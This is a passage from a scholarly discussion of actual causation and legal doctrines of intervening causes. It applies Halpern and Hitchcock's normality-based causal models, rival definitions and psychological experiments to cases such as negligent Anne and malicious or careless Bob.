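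In English criminal law, "malicious" covers more than the top step. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Regina v. Cunningham*, a man tore a gas meter off a basement pipe to steal the coins in it, and the escaping gas partly asphyxiated a woman next door. The trial court had defined malice as general wickedness. The appeal court reversed in 1957, holding that malice requires either intending the particular kind of harm or being reckless about it. A legal finding of malice could therefore put Bob on the third or fourth step. In the discussion below, malicious Bob is on the fourth because he wants a fire.

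### Careless Bob and malicious Bob

Suppose first that Bob is careless. The fire would not have happened without Anne's negligence or without Bob's carelessness, so both are causes under the 2005 definition, with no other variable changed. The three worlds that matter are these:

| Careless Bob | AN | AS | BC | BM | BT | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Witness for Anne's negligence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
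| Witness for Bob's carelessness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Anne's witness world there is no gasoline, and Bob's cigarette lands on bare ground. In Bob's witness world, he notices the gasoline and does not throw his cigarette. Both worlds satisfy all the equations and have one fault fewer than the actual world, with no new ones. They are therefore more normal than the actual world, and both causes pass the normality filter. Bob's carelessness remains in Anne's witness world, and Anne's negligence remains in Bob's. Because negligence is less typical than carelessness, Anne's witness world is more normal than Bob's, and her negligence is the better cause.

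Now suppose that Bob is malicious:

| Malicious Bob | AN | AS | BC | BM | BT | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Witness for Anne's negligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Witness for Bob's malice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both causes pass the filter again, for the same reason. But Anne's witness world now includes Bob's malice, while Bob's includes only Anne's negligence. Malice is less typical than negligence, so Bob's witness world is more normal, and his malice is the better cause.

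Bob's witness world is the same in both tables. In it, Anne has spilled gasoline, and an attentive, harmless Bob does nothing with his cigarette. Anne's witness world changes from one that is slightly less than ideal to one that contains a would-be arsonist, so her grade falls from above Bob's to below his, even though her action is the same.

One might try to rescue her grade by removing Bob's malice from her witness world as well, which would leave a world with no faults at all. Clause (b) of the 2005 definition rules this out. It requires the fire to return when Anne's negligence does, and without the malice it would not, because Bob would see the gasoline and keep his cigarette. Her negligence led to a fire only because of what was wrong with Bob, so her witness world has to include it. (Halpern and Hitchcock note that this example, unlike most of theirs, depends on the details of the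 definition.)

The acts have the same grades as the states of mind behind them. The most normal way to undo the spill is to undo Anne's negligence too, which gives the same witness world as before. Likewise, the most normal way to undo Bob's throw is to also undo whichever fault led to it.

### A lower grade and a broken chain

On the traditional legal view, Anne is not a cause when Bob is malicious, but in the model she is a cause whether or not he is. In her witness world she is not negligent and the consequences of that follow, so it is more normal than the actual world whatever Bob's state of mind. Halpern and Hitchcock introduce the example by saying that they can model the legal judgment, and Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, repeats that a causal model with a normality ordering can capture it. But the model only lowers Anne's grade as a cause and leaves the causal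 chain from her to the fire unbroken.

Only the guilt scale separates the two cases. Halpern's paper also includes two measures that he developed with Hana Chockler, degree of responsibility and degree of blame, but neither depends on whether Bob is careless or malicious. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the cause. The fire already depends on Anne's fault and on Bob's, so k is 0 and each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1. An agent's degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent thought possible, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that when Anne spills the gasoline, she thinks there is a 2% chance that a careless smoker will come by and a 0.1% chance that an arsonist will. Her degree of blame is then 0.021, no matter which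 of them turns up.

To remove Anne as a cause entirely, the modeler has to make her act typical. If the default value of AN is 1, her witness world is less normal than the actual world and fails the filter. This default would be strange for negligence, which by definition falls short of what people are supposed to do, but it would suit a variable for lawful conduct. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a crash. The belt could count as a cause of the death if it was weaker than the legal standard, but people would blame the circumstances of the crash if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force. Similarly, Anne would not count as a cause if she handled the gasoline as the rules required and some of it spilled anyway.

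However, whether Bob was careless or malicious, Anne would no longer count as a cause. That would be right if she had done nothing wrong, but the legal rule is meant for people who were at fault. To match the rule, the modeler would have to treat Anne's negligence as typical only when Bob is malicious. The mathematics allows such an ordering, but the only reason to adopt it would be to get the desired verdict, since a stranger's malice does not make spilling gasoline any more acceptable.

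It makes more sense to keep the ordering and add a rule for turning grades into a yes or a no. Knobe and Shapiro propose one in *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021), a law review article. They point out that psychologists ask people to what degree something was a cause, while a court has to decide whether it was a proximate cause, meaning a cause that can make someone liable. Under their rule for harms that needed both events, a later event supersedes an earlier one, and so frees the earlier wrongdoer, only if it is more abnormal. Added to Halpern and Hitchcock's guilt scale, this rule gives the traditional verdicts on Anne, which are that Bob's act supersedes hers if he is malicious but not if he is careless.

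Knobe and Shapiro test the rule on negligence cases in a leading treatise, *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*. In *Henningsen*, a dealer illegally sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old. The boy's mother hid it badly, and someone was shot. The dealer remained liable because, on Knobe and Shapiro's reading, the mother was no more at fault than he was. Other cases also fit the idea that courts compare the two faults. Some courts have found the seller not liable when the parents knew about the weapon and failed to hide it, but sellers are uniformly liable when the parents negligently failed to find out about the danger, which is a lesser fault.

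The treatise explains such cases by saying that the later negligence was foreseeable, but *Matthews v. Porter* (1962) is hard to explain that way. Grover Porter caused a collision through negligent driving, and Jacqueline Matthews stopped to help his injured wife. Further up the highway, another driver's negligence sent two cars sliding toward them, and one crushed Matthews. Few drivers would foresee this, yet the court held that the second driver's negligence did not supersede Porter's. The treatise's explanation works only if "foreseeable" covers anything not highly unlikely. Knobe and Shapiro can explain the ruling simply by saying that the two drivers were about equally negligent. The case therefore supports Halpern and Hitchcock's choice of a scale of guilt over one of frequency.

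Knobe and Shapiro also explain why courts might care about normality. A reasonable person plans for the normal ways things could go wrong. A driver should leave room in case the car ahead brakes suddenly, but she has no duty to bulletproof her car, even in a high-crime neighborhood. On this view, Anne should have planned for careless smokers but did not have to plan for arsonists.

The 1991 Kentucky decision about the burned grocery conflicts with the rule as it stands. Arson is far more abnormal than stacking trash against a wall, so the arsonist should have superseded the storekeeper, but the court refused to free the storekeeper on that ground. Knobe and Shapiro allow for exceptions that courts make openly for policy reasons, such as an old New York rule that made people liable only for the first building their fire burned. The Kentucky court, however, relied on the fact that the risk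 of arson was part of what made the trash dangerous. Knobe and Shapiro tentatively suggest that what a reasonable person should plan for may affect what counts as normal, which might make the decision fit the rule. Halpern and Hitchcock's grades don't need this adjustment in this case, because without an added rule they leave both the arsonist and the storekeeper as causes, as the court did.

### Changing the story

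The ranking of Anne and Bob depends on how their faults compare, so small changes to the story can alter it. Anne remains a cause of the fire in every row of this table.

| Change | Better cause |
|---|---|
| Bob's carelessness amounts to negligence | Neither, the grades are equal |
| Bob is reckless: he sees the gasoline and throws anyway, without wanting a fire | Bob |
| Anne is reckless and Bob is malicious | Bob |
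| Anne and Bob are both malicious | Neither, the grades are equal |
| The modeler declines to compare Anne's fault with Bob's | No ranking |
| Malicious Bob throws only if there is gasoline | Bob, if malice counts as a fault even when he does nothing |

Making Anne reckless changes no verdict, because recklessness is still one step below intention. If Bob is reckless and Anne is only negligent, he ranks above her and is the better cause, even without malice. Under Hart and Honoré's formula, Anne would still be responsible, because the later person must intend to exploit the situation and a reckless Bob does not. Under Knobe and Shapiro's rule, she would not be. Knobe and Shapiro cite medical cases in support of their approach, since courts distinguish gross malpractice from ordinary malpractice. They think the obvious explanation is that gross malpractice is morally worse, and that Hart and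 Honoré had to give an artificial explanation because they wanted to keep moral judgments out of causation.

The formula and the model also disagree when both people are malicious. Suppose Anne spills the gasoline in the hope of a fire, and Bob, who has never met her, lights it for reasons of his own. Under the formula, she is still not responsible for the fire. In the model, their faults rank equally, so the two witness worlds are equally normal and neither person is the better cause. Under Knobe and Shapiro's rule, neither supersedes the other. The results differ because the formula depends mainly on whether Bob's act was free and informed, and the model on how his fault compares with hers.

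The case of Simon Kennedy shows how large this difference can be. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin, and Marco Bosque injected himself with it and died. Both acts were necessary for the death. Kennedy broke the law by supplying the drug, while Bosque harmed only himself, so on a scale of guilt Kennedy's act is less typical and therefore the better cause. Yet the House of Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter because Bosque had made an informed choice. The guilt scale gives the traditional result for Anne and Bob because Bob's free act also happens to be the more wicked one.

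If the modeler does not compare the faults, the two witness worlds are incomparable. Each is still more normal than the actual world, so Anne and Bob both pass the filter, but neither ranks above the other, whether Bob is careless or malicious. The bodyguard's antidote failed the filter because its witness world was incomparable with the actual world, whereas here only the two witness worlds are incomparable with each other. Halpern and Hitchcock's companion paper starts from incomparability, so without the guilt scale their theory would not distinguish the careless Bob from the malicious one.

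Finally, Bob may throw the cigarette only because the gasoline is there. In the original equation he throws it even if Anne spills nothing, which is odd for an arsonist. A better equation for this version of the story is

BT = max(BC, min(BM, AS)).

A careless Bob still throws no matter what, but a malicious one now waits for gasoline. Anne's witness world becomes

(AN = 0, AS = 0, BC = 0, BM = 1, BT = 0, F = 0).

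In Anne's witness world, Bob is malicious but keeps his cigarette. If malice counts as a fault even then, his malice remains the better cause of the fire. But criminal law grades the state of mind with which people act and does not punish a wish they never act on. A modeler who follows the law would find nothing atypical in Anne's witness world, and Anne would become the better cause, contrary to the traditional verdict.

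The new equation also makes Anne's negligence a cause of Bob's throw, since he would not have thrown the cigarette without the spill. In the original model he would have thrown it anyway, so her negligence did not affect his decision.

### The match, the rum and the insurer

Halpern and Hitchcock use a different device for harms that are remote from the original act. Their example is the chain from the match on the ship to the insurance executive's suicide. They attribute the example to *Regina v. Faulkner*, an 1877 Irish case, and say that the executive's widow sued and lost because the match was not a legal cause of his death.

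The case was in fact a criminal appeal. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library, Robert Faulkner, a sailor on the *Zemindar*, bored a hole in a cask to steal rum, lit a match to see how to plug the leak, and set fire to the ship. The trial court had told the jury to convict him of arson if he had meant to steal. The appeal court rejected the idea that he was responsible for everything that would not have happened without the theft. The case summary *Regina v Faulkner* records that the court quashed his conviction, and quotes a judge who held that the damage had to be intentional, though knowing it was probable might be enough. Neither account mentions a suicide or a widow. The decision concerned Faulkner's state of mind about the fire, so it is more relevant to the guilt scale than to remoteness.

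The example still works as a story. Each link after the match needs the previous link and one more condition:

- rum ignites = min(match, rum nearby);
- ship burns = min(rum ignites, other flammable material);
- Lloyd's loses money = min(ship burns, insurance policy);
- suicide = min(Lloyd's loses money, executive's instability).

The match ranks below Lloyd's loss because its witness world has to keep more of these atypical conditions. The same reasoning ranks the links between them:

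| Cause | Atypical conditions in its best witness world |
|---|---|
| Match | Rum nearby, other flammable material, insurance policy, instability |
| Rum igniting | Other flammable material, insurance policy, instability |
| Ship burning | Insurance policy, instability |
| Lloyd's loss | Instability |

Each row contains everything in the row below it, so the witness worlds become more normal from top to bottom. The modeler therefore doesn't have to decide whether an insurance policy is less normal than a cask of rum. Anne and Bob, by contrast, each need exactly one atypical condition, the other's fault, so the modeler cannot rank them by attenuation without the guilt scale.

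Attenuation can occur without wrongdoing or even a surprising choice. David Lewis imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The runner-up takes a post elsewhere and displaces a third candidate, who goes to another university, meets a spouse there and has a child, who later dies. Lewis held that his letter was a cause of the death, but a "sensitive" one that depended on an elaborate set of circumstances. The philosopher James Woodward calls such causes unstable. Everyone acts freely and nobody does anything wrong, so a scale based on guilt could not lower the letter's grade, but attenuation still does.

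Like the guilt scale, attenuation lowers a grade without breaking the chain of causation. The match's witness world is more normal than the actual world because the match is also lit in the actual world, so the match passes the filter and remains a weak cause of the suicide. A court that denies the match was a cause needs a further rule about how weak is too weak. Knobe and Shapiro's rule compares one abnormal event with another, so it does not provide a cutoff for a long series of unusual conditions.

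Michael Moore rejects the doctrine of intervening causes and wants to replace it with attenuation, the idea that causation weakens in proportion to the number of events between the cause and the harm. On this view, Anne is less of a cause than Bob because her act came earlier. But the number of events is the same whether Bob is careless or malicious, so Moore cannot use it to explain why Bob's state of mind should matter.

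In *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, Beebee (2013) argues that there is no such number. A wedding includes the vows, the hymns and every step the bride takes, each with its own parts. With no principled place to stop dividing, infinitely many events lie between any two. She also points out that some effects hardly seem to fade. A 1975 New Zealand law lets Māori bring claims over harm from government policies going back to 1840. Moore, however, thinks causation can fade within a single streetcar journey. In his example, a driver speeds early on and so arrives just as a tree falls and injures a passenger. Moore holds that the speeding is too remote from the injury to count.

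Halpern and Hitchcock's version avoids both problems because it depends on how unusual the conditions are. The number of events and the passage of time don't matter in themselves. An old injustice can have a high grade if little else out of the ordinary was needed to produce its effects. The driver's speeding has a lower grade because a tree also had to fall at exactly the wrong moment for the harm to occur.

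Beebee's remaining objection applies to both theories. She argues that courts need a measure of causal strength, not just an ordering, because judges may have to sentence people in proportion to their contribution and treat different cases consistently. A normality ordering ranks the worlds of a single model and has no units. It can rank Anne below malicious Bob and the match below Lloyd's loss, but it cannot show whether Anne contributed more to her fire than the sailor did to the suicide.

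## Where a model can place the freedom of an act

Hart and Honoré's formula requires the later person's act to be free, deliberate and informed. Halpern and Hitchcock's six-variable model has a variable for whether Bob notices the gasoline ("informed") and one for whether he is malicious ("deliberate"), but none for whether he acts freely. Adding one would make little difference, because the equations and the normality ordering work the same way whatever the variables' labels mean. A modeler who wants freedom to matter has to represent it in some other way, such as by an atypical value of a root variable for the choice, a separate variable for the intention behind it, or an atypical way of responding to earlier events.

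### A choice as a root variable or a downstream one

The simplest method is to make Bob's throw a root variable with the default value 0, as in the three-variable model of the fire. No other variable in the model, including Anne's spill, then causes his throw. This fits the idea, which Moore rejects, that a free choice starts a new causal chain. But lightning, which is not a free act, is also a root variable in the models of the forest fire, because a root variable is only one whose causes the modeler did not trace further.

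This placement also leaves out part of the legal rule. Under Hart and Honoré's formula, the second person must mean to exploit the situation that the first created, so his act has to depend on hers. The equation T = S expresses this dependence and makes T a downstream variable. With the variables in the order (S, T, F), the worlds that matter are

- the actual world, (1, 1, 1);
- the witness world for Anne's spill, (0, 0, 0);
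- the witness world for Bob's throw, (1, 0, 0).

Downstream variables typically obey their equations, but the witness world for Bob's throw violates T = S. That world is therefore less normal than the actual one, so his throw fails the normality filter, while Anne's spill passes. Because Bob decided to exploit the spill, Anne is the only cause of the fire in this model, which reverses the traditional verdict.

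### The two bodyguards

Halpern and Hitchcock address a similar problem with an example from Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007). Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. One puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the other waits until it is there before adding poison. The victim survives. Most people judge that the antidote did not cause the survival, since without it there would have been no poison to neutralize.

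Let A = 1 if the antidote goes in, P = 1 if the poison does, and V = 1 if the victim survives. The equations are P = A and V = max(A, 1 − P), and all three variables are actually 1. The 2005 definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, because the victim dies if the modeler holds the poison in place and removes the antidote. The witness world is (A = 0, P = 1, V = 0). The equations match those of the assassin with a backup, where the corresponding verdict is correct.

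Giving A and P the default value 0 does not help. The witness world would have one atypical value fewer than the actual world, and the antidote would pass the filter. Halpern and Hitchcock call this a subtle mistake, because P depends on A. What the modeler should rank, in their view, is the ways in which the second guard might respond to the antidote. From most to least typical, these are

1. he adds no poison whatever happens;
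2. he adds poison only if the antidote is there;
3. he adds poison whatever happens.

In the actual world he responds in the second way. In the witness world he poisons a drink that contains no antidote, which only the third way allows. The witness world is more typical with respect to the antidote but less typical with respect to his response, so the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote fails the filter.

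A root variable I for the guard's intentions can encode the same ranking. I is 0 if the intentions are benign, 1 if deceitful and 2 if murderous, and P is then 0, A or 1 respectively. A witness world for the antidote must either keep the deceitful intention and break the equation for P, or replace the intention with a murderous one. Neither world is at least as normal as the actual world, so the verdict stays the same.

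The guard's act is deliberate even though it depends completely on what his partner does. Bob's opportunism can be modeled the same way. Suppose that the most typical response to spilled gasoline is to keep one's cigarette, and that throwing it only because the gasoline is there is less typical. Bob's witness world, in which he sees the gasoline and does nothing, is then more normal than the actual world, so his throw passes the filter.

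Anne is still the better cause, however. An opportunist and a harmless man behave alike when there is no gasoline. A world contains only the values of the variables, so nothing in Anne's witness world, (0, 0, 0), shows that Bob was waiting for his chance. A separate variable for his malice would show this, since it stays at 1 whether or not he acts on it. This is a good reason to give intention its own variable, provided the modeler is willing to count malice as a fault even when it is not acted on.

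### Coerced acts

An act can be intentional without being free. A guard whose children were being held hostage might also add poison only after the antidote, and his pattern of response would be the same as the deceitful guard's.

The fire can show what coercion does to the verdict. Let M = 1 if Bob is malicious and G = 1 if a gunman forces him to throw the cigarette, with T = max(G, M) and F = min(S, T). In one case Bob is malicious and there is no gunman; in the other there is a gunman and no malice. Under the 2005 definition, the best witness worlds are these:

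| Best witness world | S | G | M | T | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Anne's spill, if Bob is malicious | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| For Anne's spill, if Bob is coerced | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| For Bob's throw, in both cases | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If gunmen are as unusual as malicious smokers and the modeler ranks worlds by a statistical norm, the first two worlds are equally normal. Anne's ranking relative to Bob is then the same whether he chose to throw or was forced to at gunpoint.

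The modeler can separate the cases by ranking G = 1 and M = 1 differently. This changes Anne's grade but not the grade of Bob's throw, because the throw's witness world contains neither the threat nor the malice. The guilt scale from the earlier model does not separate the cases, because threatening someone with a gun is an intentional wrong and so ranks with malice. The scale would separate Bob's malicious throw from a case where he dropped the cigarette because a wasp stung him. Nobody is at fault for a sting, so Anne's negligence would then be the better cause. The scale therefore distinguishes a free act from an unfree one only when they also differ in how much guilt somebody bears.

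### The act and the motive under the modified definition

Halpern and Hitchcock's legal example depends on details of the definition of causation, but they do not say which ones. One can find out by changing the definition and reworking the example.

The most important alternative is the modified definition, which Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, introduced because he thought that what matters is what actually happened. It replaces AC2 with a simpler condition. There must be a set of variables W, with actual values w, and a value x′ for the candidate such that

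(M, u) ⊨ [X = x′, W = w] ¬φ.

The modeler may hold other variables at their actual values but may not set them to different ones. Clause (b) then follows automatically, so it is no longer needed. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under both definitions, and notes that the normality filter applies unchanged to the modified definition.

Since the fire would not have happened without Bob's throw, one might expect the change to make no difference. But the filter depends on which witness worlds are available, and here the two definitions differ. Suppose Bob is malicious. Under the 2005 definition, the throw shares the malice's witness world, because the modeler can set BT and BM to 0 together. Under the modified definition, BM must stay at 1. The only witness world for the throw is

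(AN = 1, AS = 1, BC = 0, BM = 1, BT = 0, F = 0).

In the witness world for Bob's throw, Bob wants a fire and sees the gasoline but does not throw, which violates BT = max(BC, BM, 1 − AS). BT is therefore less typical than in the actual world, and no other variable is more typical, so the throw fails the filter. Anne's spill fails in the same way, because in its witness world she is negligent but spills nothing.

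| Malicious Bob | 2005 definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anne's negligence | Passes | Passes |
| Anne's spill | Passes, with the same grade as her negligence | Fails |
| Bob's malice | Passes, and is better than her negligence | Passes, and is better than her negligence |
| Bob's throw | Passes, with the same grade as his malice | Fails |

The two faults keep their ranking, but the acts no longer count as causes. This is strange for a legal example, since the law punishes people for what they do. The throw also cannot count as part of a larger cause that includes the malice, because the malice is sufficient alone and AC3 removes the rest.

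Under the modified definition, no single downstream event can pass the filter unless the modeler makes an exception. Everything upstream of a candidate cause keeps its actual value, so changing a downstream variable always violates its equation, and no root variable becomes more typical to compensate. If Bob's choice is a root variable, however, changing it violates no equation, and the throw passes under both definitions.

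The modeler can make an exception and treat Bob's restraint as typical whatever his intentions, because people should not throw cigarettes into gasoline. Halpern and Hitchcock allow such exceptions in their companion paper. With this exception, the throw passes the normality test, but the witness worlds for the spill and the throw both contain Anne's negligence and Bob's malice, so neither act ranks above the other on the guilt scale.

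In *Actual Causality*, a critical review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour object to a similar exception. In Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. The modified definition counts her throw as a cause by holding fixed that Billy's rock never hit. This requires a world in which Suzy does not throw and Billy, though accurate, misses. If that world is abnormal, the normality filter excludes Suzy's throw as a cause. Halpern answers that the world does not seem so abnormal, and the reviewers accuse him of assuming what he needs. The exception for Bob is easier to defend because there is a rule against what he did, and that rule holds regardless of its effect on the verdict.

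Going back to an older definition causes a different problem. Halpern and Pearl's original version, from 2001, required the outcome to return only when all the variables in W had their new values, while the 2005 definition also checks every smaller selection of them. The original version permits a witness world for Anne's negligence in which the modeler removes Bob's malice but forces him to throw anyway:

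(AN = 0, AS = 0, BC = 0, BM = 0, BT = 1, F = 0).

Nobody is at fault in this world, and it obeys every equation, since Bob drops cigarettes on bare ground. Anne would therefore be the better cause even if Bob were malicious. The 2005 definition blocks this because it also requires checking the case without the forced throw, in which there is no fire. Halpern and Pearl had added this check for another reason, which was to avoid counting loading a gun that nobody fired as a cause of a prisoner's death.

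### The obedient gang

Even without the filter, the modified definition can exclude a deliberate act as a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang leader who orders a henchman to join him in a murder. Both shoot at once, and either shot would have killed the victim. Let L be the leader's shot, H the henchman's and D the death, with H = L and D = max(L, H). If the leader had not fired, the henchman would not have either and the victim would have lived, so the leader's shot is a cause. If only the henchman had held his fire, the victim would still have died, so the henchman's shot is not a cause. It is not part of a cause either, because the leader's shot is a cause by itself. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result".

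The henchman's causal status depends on where the modeler places his choice. If H is a root variable, the deaths with and without each shot follow the pattern of the dry forest with lightning and a match. Neither shot is a cause alone, but the two together are, and each is part of the cause. However, this model omits the fact that he shot because he was told to. A root variable for his willingness to obey would keep that fact but would not make him a cause, since removing his willingness does not save the victim.

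The 2005 definition treats the henchman more plausibly. It lets the modeler set the leader's shot to 0 and test the henchman's shot on its own, so both shots are causes. They have the same grade because they share a witness world in which neither man fires.

### Ranking outside circumstances instead of worlds

Halpern, in *Actual Causality* (2016), gives legal doctrines of intervening causes a section of their own and then presents an alternative way to use normality. As Rosenberg and Glymour explain it, the alternative ranks contexts, the outside circumstances that fix the values of the variables. Write C(ψ) for the set of contexts in which ψ is true. The filter then becomes

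C(X = x′, W = w, ¬φ) ⪰ C(X = x, φ).

The circumstances in which the altered values hold and the outcome does not occur must be at least as normal as those in which the candidate cause and the outcome both occur. Informally, the reviewers take the most normal context in a set to represent the whole set.

The alternative avoids the problem with Bob's throw because every context produces a world that obeys the equations. In one context of the six-variable model, Anne is negligent, Bob is attentive and harmless, he keeps his cigarette, and no fire occurs. This context is more normal than any in which he throws the cigarette and a fire follows, so the throw passes the normality test.

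However, the difference between careless and malicious Bob disappears. The contexts in which Anne is not negligent and there is no fire include one in which Bob is harmless too. That context is also among those in which Bob is not malicious and there is no fire. Anne's negligence and Bob's malice therefore get the same grade, and so do her negligence and his carelessness. The original ordering lowered Anne's grade because Bob was still malicious in her witness world, but a set of contexts also includes circumstances in which he was never malicious.

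Another proposal in the book comes closer to favoring an agent for acting later. Person A flips a switch left or right. Person B sees this, wants a light to come on, and turns it on by flipping a second switch to match. Halpern's intuition is that B's act caused the light to come on and A's did not. The modified definition counts both acts as causes, and none of the earlier uses of normality distinguishes them. He therefore suggests preferring the witness that requires the smaller change from the actual world. Showing that B's act made a difference requires changing only B's switch, while showing that A's did requires changing A's switch and also stopping B from matching it.

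This rule ranks the person who responds above the one who acted first, without reference to guilt. But it would rank B just as high if B were a machine that copied the position of the first switch. The rule ranks Anne and Bob equally, since removing her negligence takes one change and so does removing his malice or carelessness. Rosenberg and Glymour also object that the rule counts holding a variable at its actual value as a change, although the modified definition relies on holding variables at their actual values.

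### Rival accounts of defaults

Some philosophers use defaults to identify causal processes, without ranking whole worlds. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, Ned Hall's 2007 theory counts a candidate as a cause if the outcome depends on it in a suitable simpler version of the actual context, called a reduction. If the actual context counts as a reduction of itself, both Anne's spill and Bob's throw are causes, since the fire already depends on each. Bob's malice makes no difference to this result unless something is added to the theory. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that one could add their grades by ranking the worlds the theory uses as witnesses.

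Hitchcock's 2007 account is one of a group of theories that define the default as how a system develops when nothing disturbs it. The classic example is a body that keeps moving at a constant speed in a straight line. This definition works well for a stone but is awkward for a free agent. A person whom nobody threatens or manipulates is undisturbed, so one could say that his free acts are his default behavior and that coercion is the departure from it. The legal rule requires the opposite classification, so the modeler must choose some other default for Bob, such as what a law-abiding smoker would do.

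Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, divides the values of each variable into default and deviant ones. One event produces another if an unbroken process of deviant states links them, and production is sufficient for causation. If spilling, throwing and burning are all deviant, then the spill and the throw both produce the fire. If Bob throws because of the spill, his throw is part of the process that Anne started. Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, likewise treats everything along a causal process as an effect of whatever started it. A deliberate act like Bob's therefore does not stop Anne's spill from being a cause of the fire.

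The 2018 theory has no degrees of deviance, so on that theory malice is no more deviant than carelessness. Gallow concedes in a footnote that degrees may be needed, and perhaps directions as well, since a wrong act and an exceptionally generous one depart from the norm in opposite ways. Halpern and Hitchcock's statistical norm doesn't distinguish directions either. A stranger who risks his life to put out a fire may be as unusual as one who starts it, and a ranking by frequency would then rank both acts equally.

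Gallow's theory has an advantage when the modeler is unsure how much of Bob's psychology to include. Gallow designed it so that removing an inessential variable never changes a verdict, and argues that the theories of Hitchcock, Halpern and Pearl all lack this property.

### Choices that the equations leave open

In all these models, the context and the equations together fix what Bob does. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drops this requirement, so an equation can allow several values. Bob's equation could then be

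- T = 0 if S = 0;
- T = 0 or T = 1 if S = 1.

Anne's spill gives him the opportunity, and he may or may not take it. This placement combines advantages of the two earlier ones. His throw depends on her spill, since he could not have thrown without it, yet a world in which he sees the gasoline and keeps his cigarette is consistent with the equations. If a modeler applied the normality filter here and made T = 0 the default, the throw would pass the filter even with Anne's spill held fixed.

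However, the same open equation would describe a man whose trembling hand might drop his cigarette at the sight of gasoline, so an open equation does not imply a free choice. Anne would also still be the better cause, because her witness world again does not show what Bob would have done given the chance.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defines actual cause for such models using a general form of counterfactual dependence and the idea of simplifying a model's structure. He deliberately derives the definition from how causal claims are used to communicate and learn a model, rather than from intuitions about examples, so one should not expect it to match the legal verdict on malicious Bob. If the definition uses only the model's structure, the isomorphism problem returns, because a malicious choice and a trembling hand can have identical equations.

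Rosenberg and Glymour report that Halpern handles chance by turning a model with probabilities into a set of deterministic models, each with its own probability, and working out how likely it is that one event caused another. This treats an undetermined choice as one that some unknown outside circumstance determines. The reviewers apply this method to a henchman who obeys with probability p. In the cases where he shoots, his shot is still not a cause under the modified definition, so the probability that he caused the death is 0 whatever p is.

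*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) argues that Beckers's models are still not expressive enough for actions that unfold over time. It distinguishes what certainly causes an outcome from what possibly causes it, for agents who do not control the results of their actions and do not know what the environment will do. Anne is in this position when she spills the gasoline, because whether a fire follows is up to Bob. But she is in the same position if the next smoker might fail to notice the gasoline, so her uncertainty does not explain why a smoker's malice should relieve her when a smoker's carelessness would not.

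## Experiments on whether people select deliberate acts for being abnormal

In the models of Anne and Bob, a deliberate act stands out as a cause only if it is also abnormal. If people judge causes this way, they should rate an act as more of a cause when it breaks a rule, even if the act is deliberate in either case. Making an act deliberate should raise its rating only if that also makes the act more abnormal. Many experiments support the first prediction, but the second is harder to test because in most stories about harm the deliberate act is also the wicked or unusual one.

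Halpern and Hitchcock themselves leave open which factors do affect people's causal judgments and which ones should.

### Two people take a pen

In the best-known experiment, by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups usually take the pens anyway, despite her repeated e-mails. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

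Each participant rated one sentence, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Hitchcock and Knobe report in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that the average rating was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant, which are 1.2 points above and below the midpoint of 4.

Both acts were necessary for the problem to occur, both were deliberate, and both were what people in those positions usually do. The only difference was that the rule allowed assistants, but not professors, to take pens. A modeler who makes taking a pen atypical for professors and typical for assistants gets a similar result from the normality filter, which admits the professor's act as a cause and excludes the assistant's. People did not think the assistant's act caused the problem even though it was deliberate, so being deliberate is not enough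 for an act to be selected as a cause.

*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes several follow-ups. When the department allowed professors to take pens too, people were significantly less inclined to call the professor a cause. When only the assistants were allowed to take pens, but the professors always took them and the assistants never did, people still tended to name the professor. In another study, people with opposite moral views on abortion and euthanasia made opposite causal judgments about those who performed them. Halpern and Hitchcock's theory allows for such disagreement, as it did for the dispute over the unwatered flowers.

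Hitchcock and Knobe propose that people name as causes the events they find it natural to imagine away. They draw on a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which a Mr. Jones dies on his way home from work because a truck driver runs a red light. Participants completed an "if only" thought from his family's point of view. They tended to wish he had left at his regular time in the version where he left work early, and that he had taken his regular route in the version where he took a scenic one. In both versions, they tended to replace what was unusual with what was normal for him.

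### When one person's wrongdoing lowers another's rating

Under the legal rule about intervening acts, Bob's state of mind changes the verdict on Anne. In *Causal Superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) tested for this effect by varying one person's act while keeping the other's the same. They took the idea from *Carter v. Towne*, an 1870 case in which the defendant sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child was hurt. The court held that the seller had not caused the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

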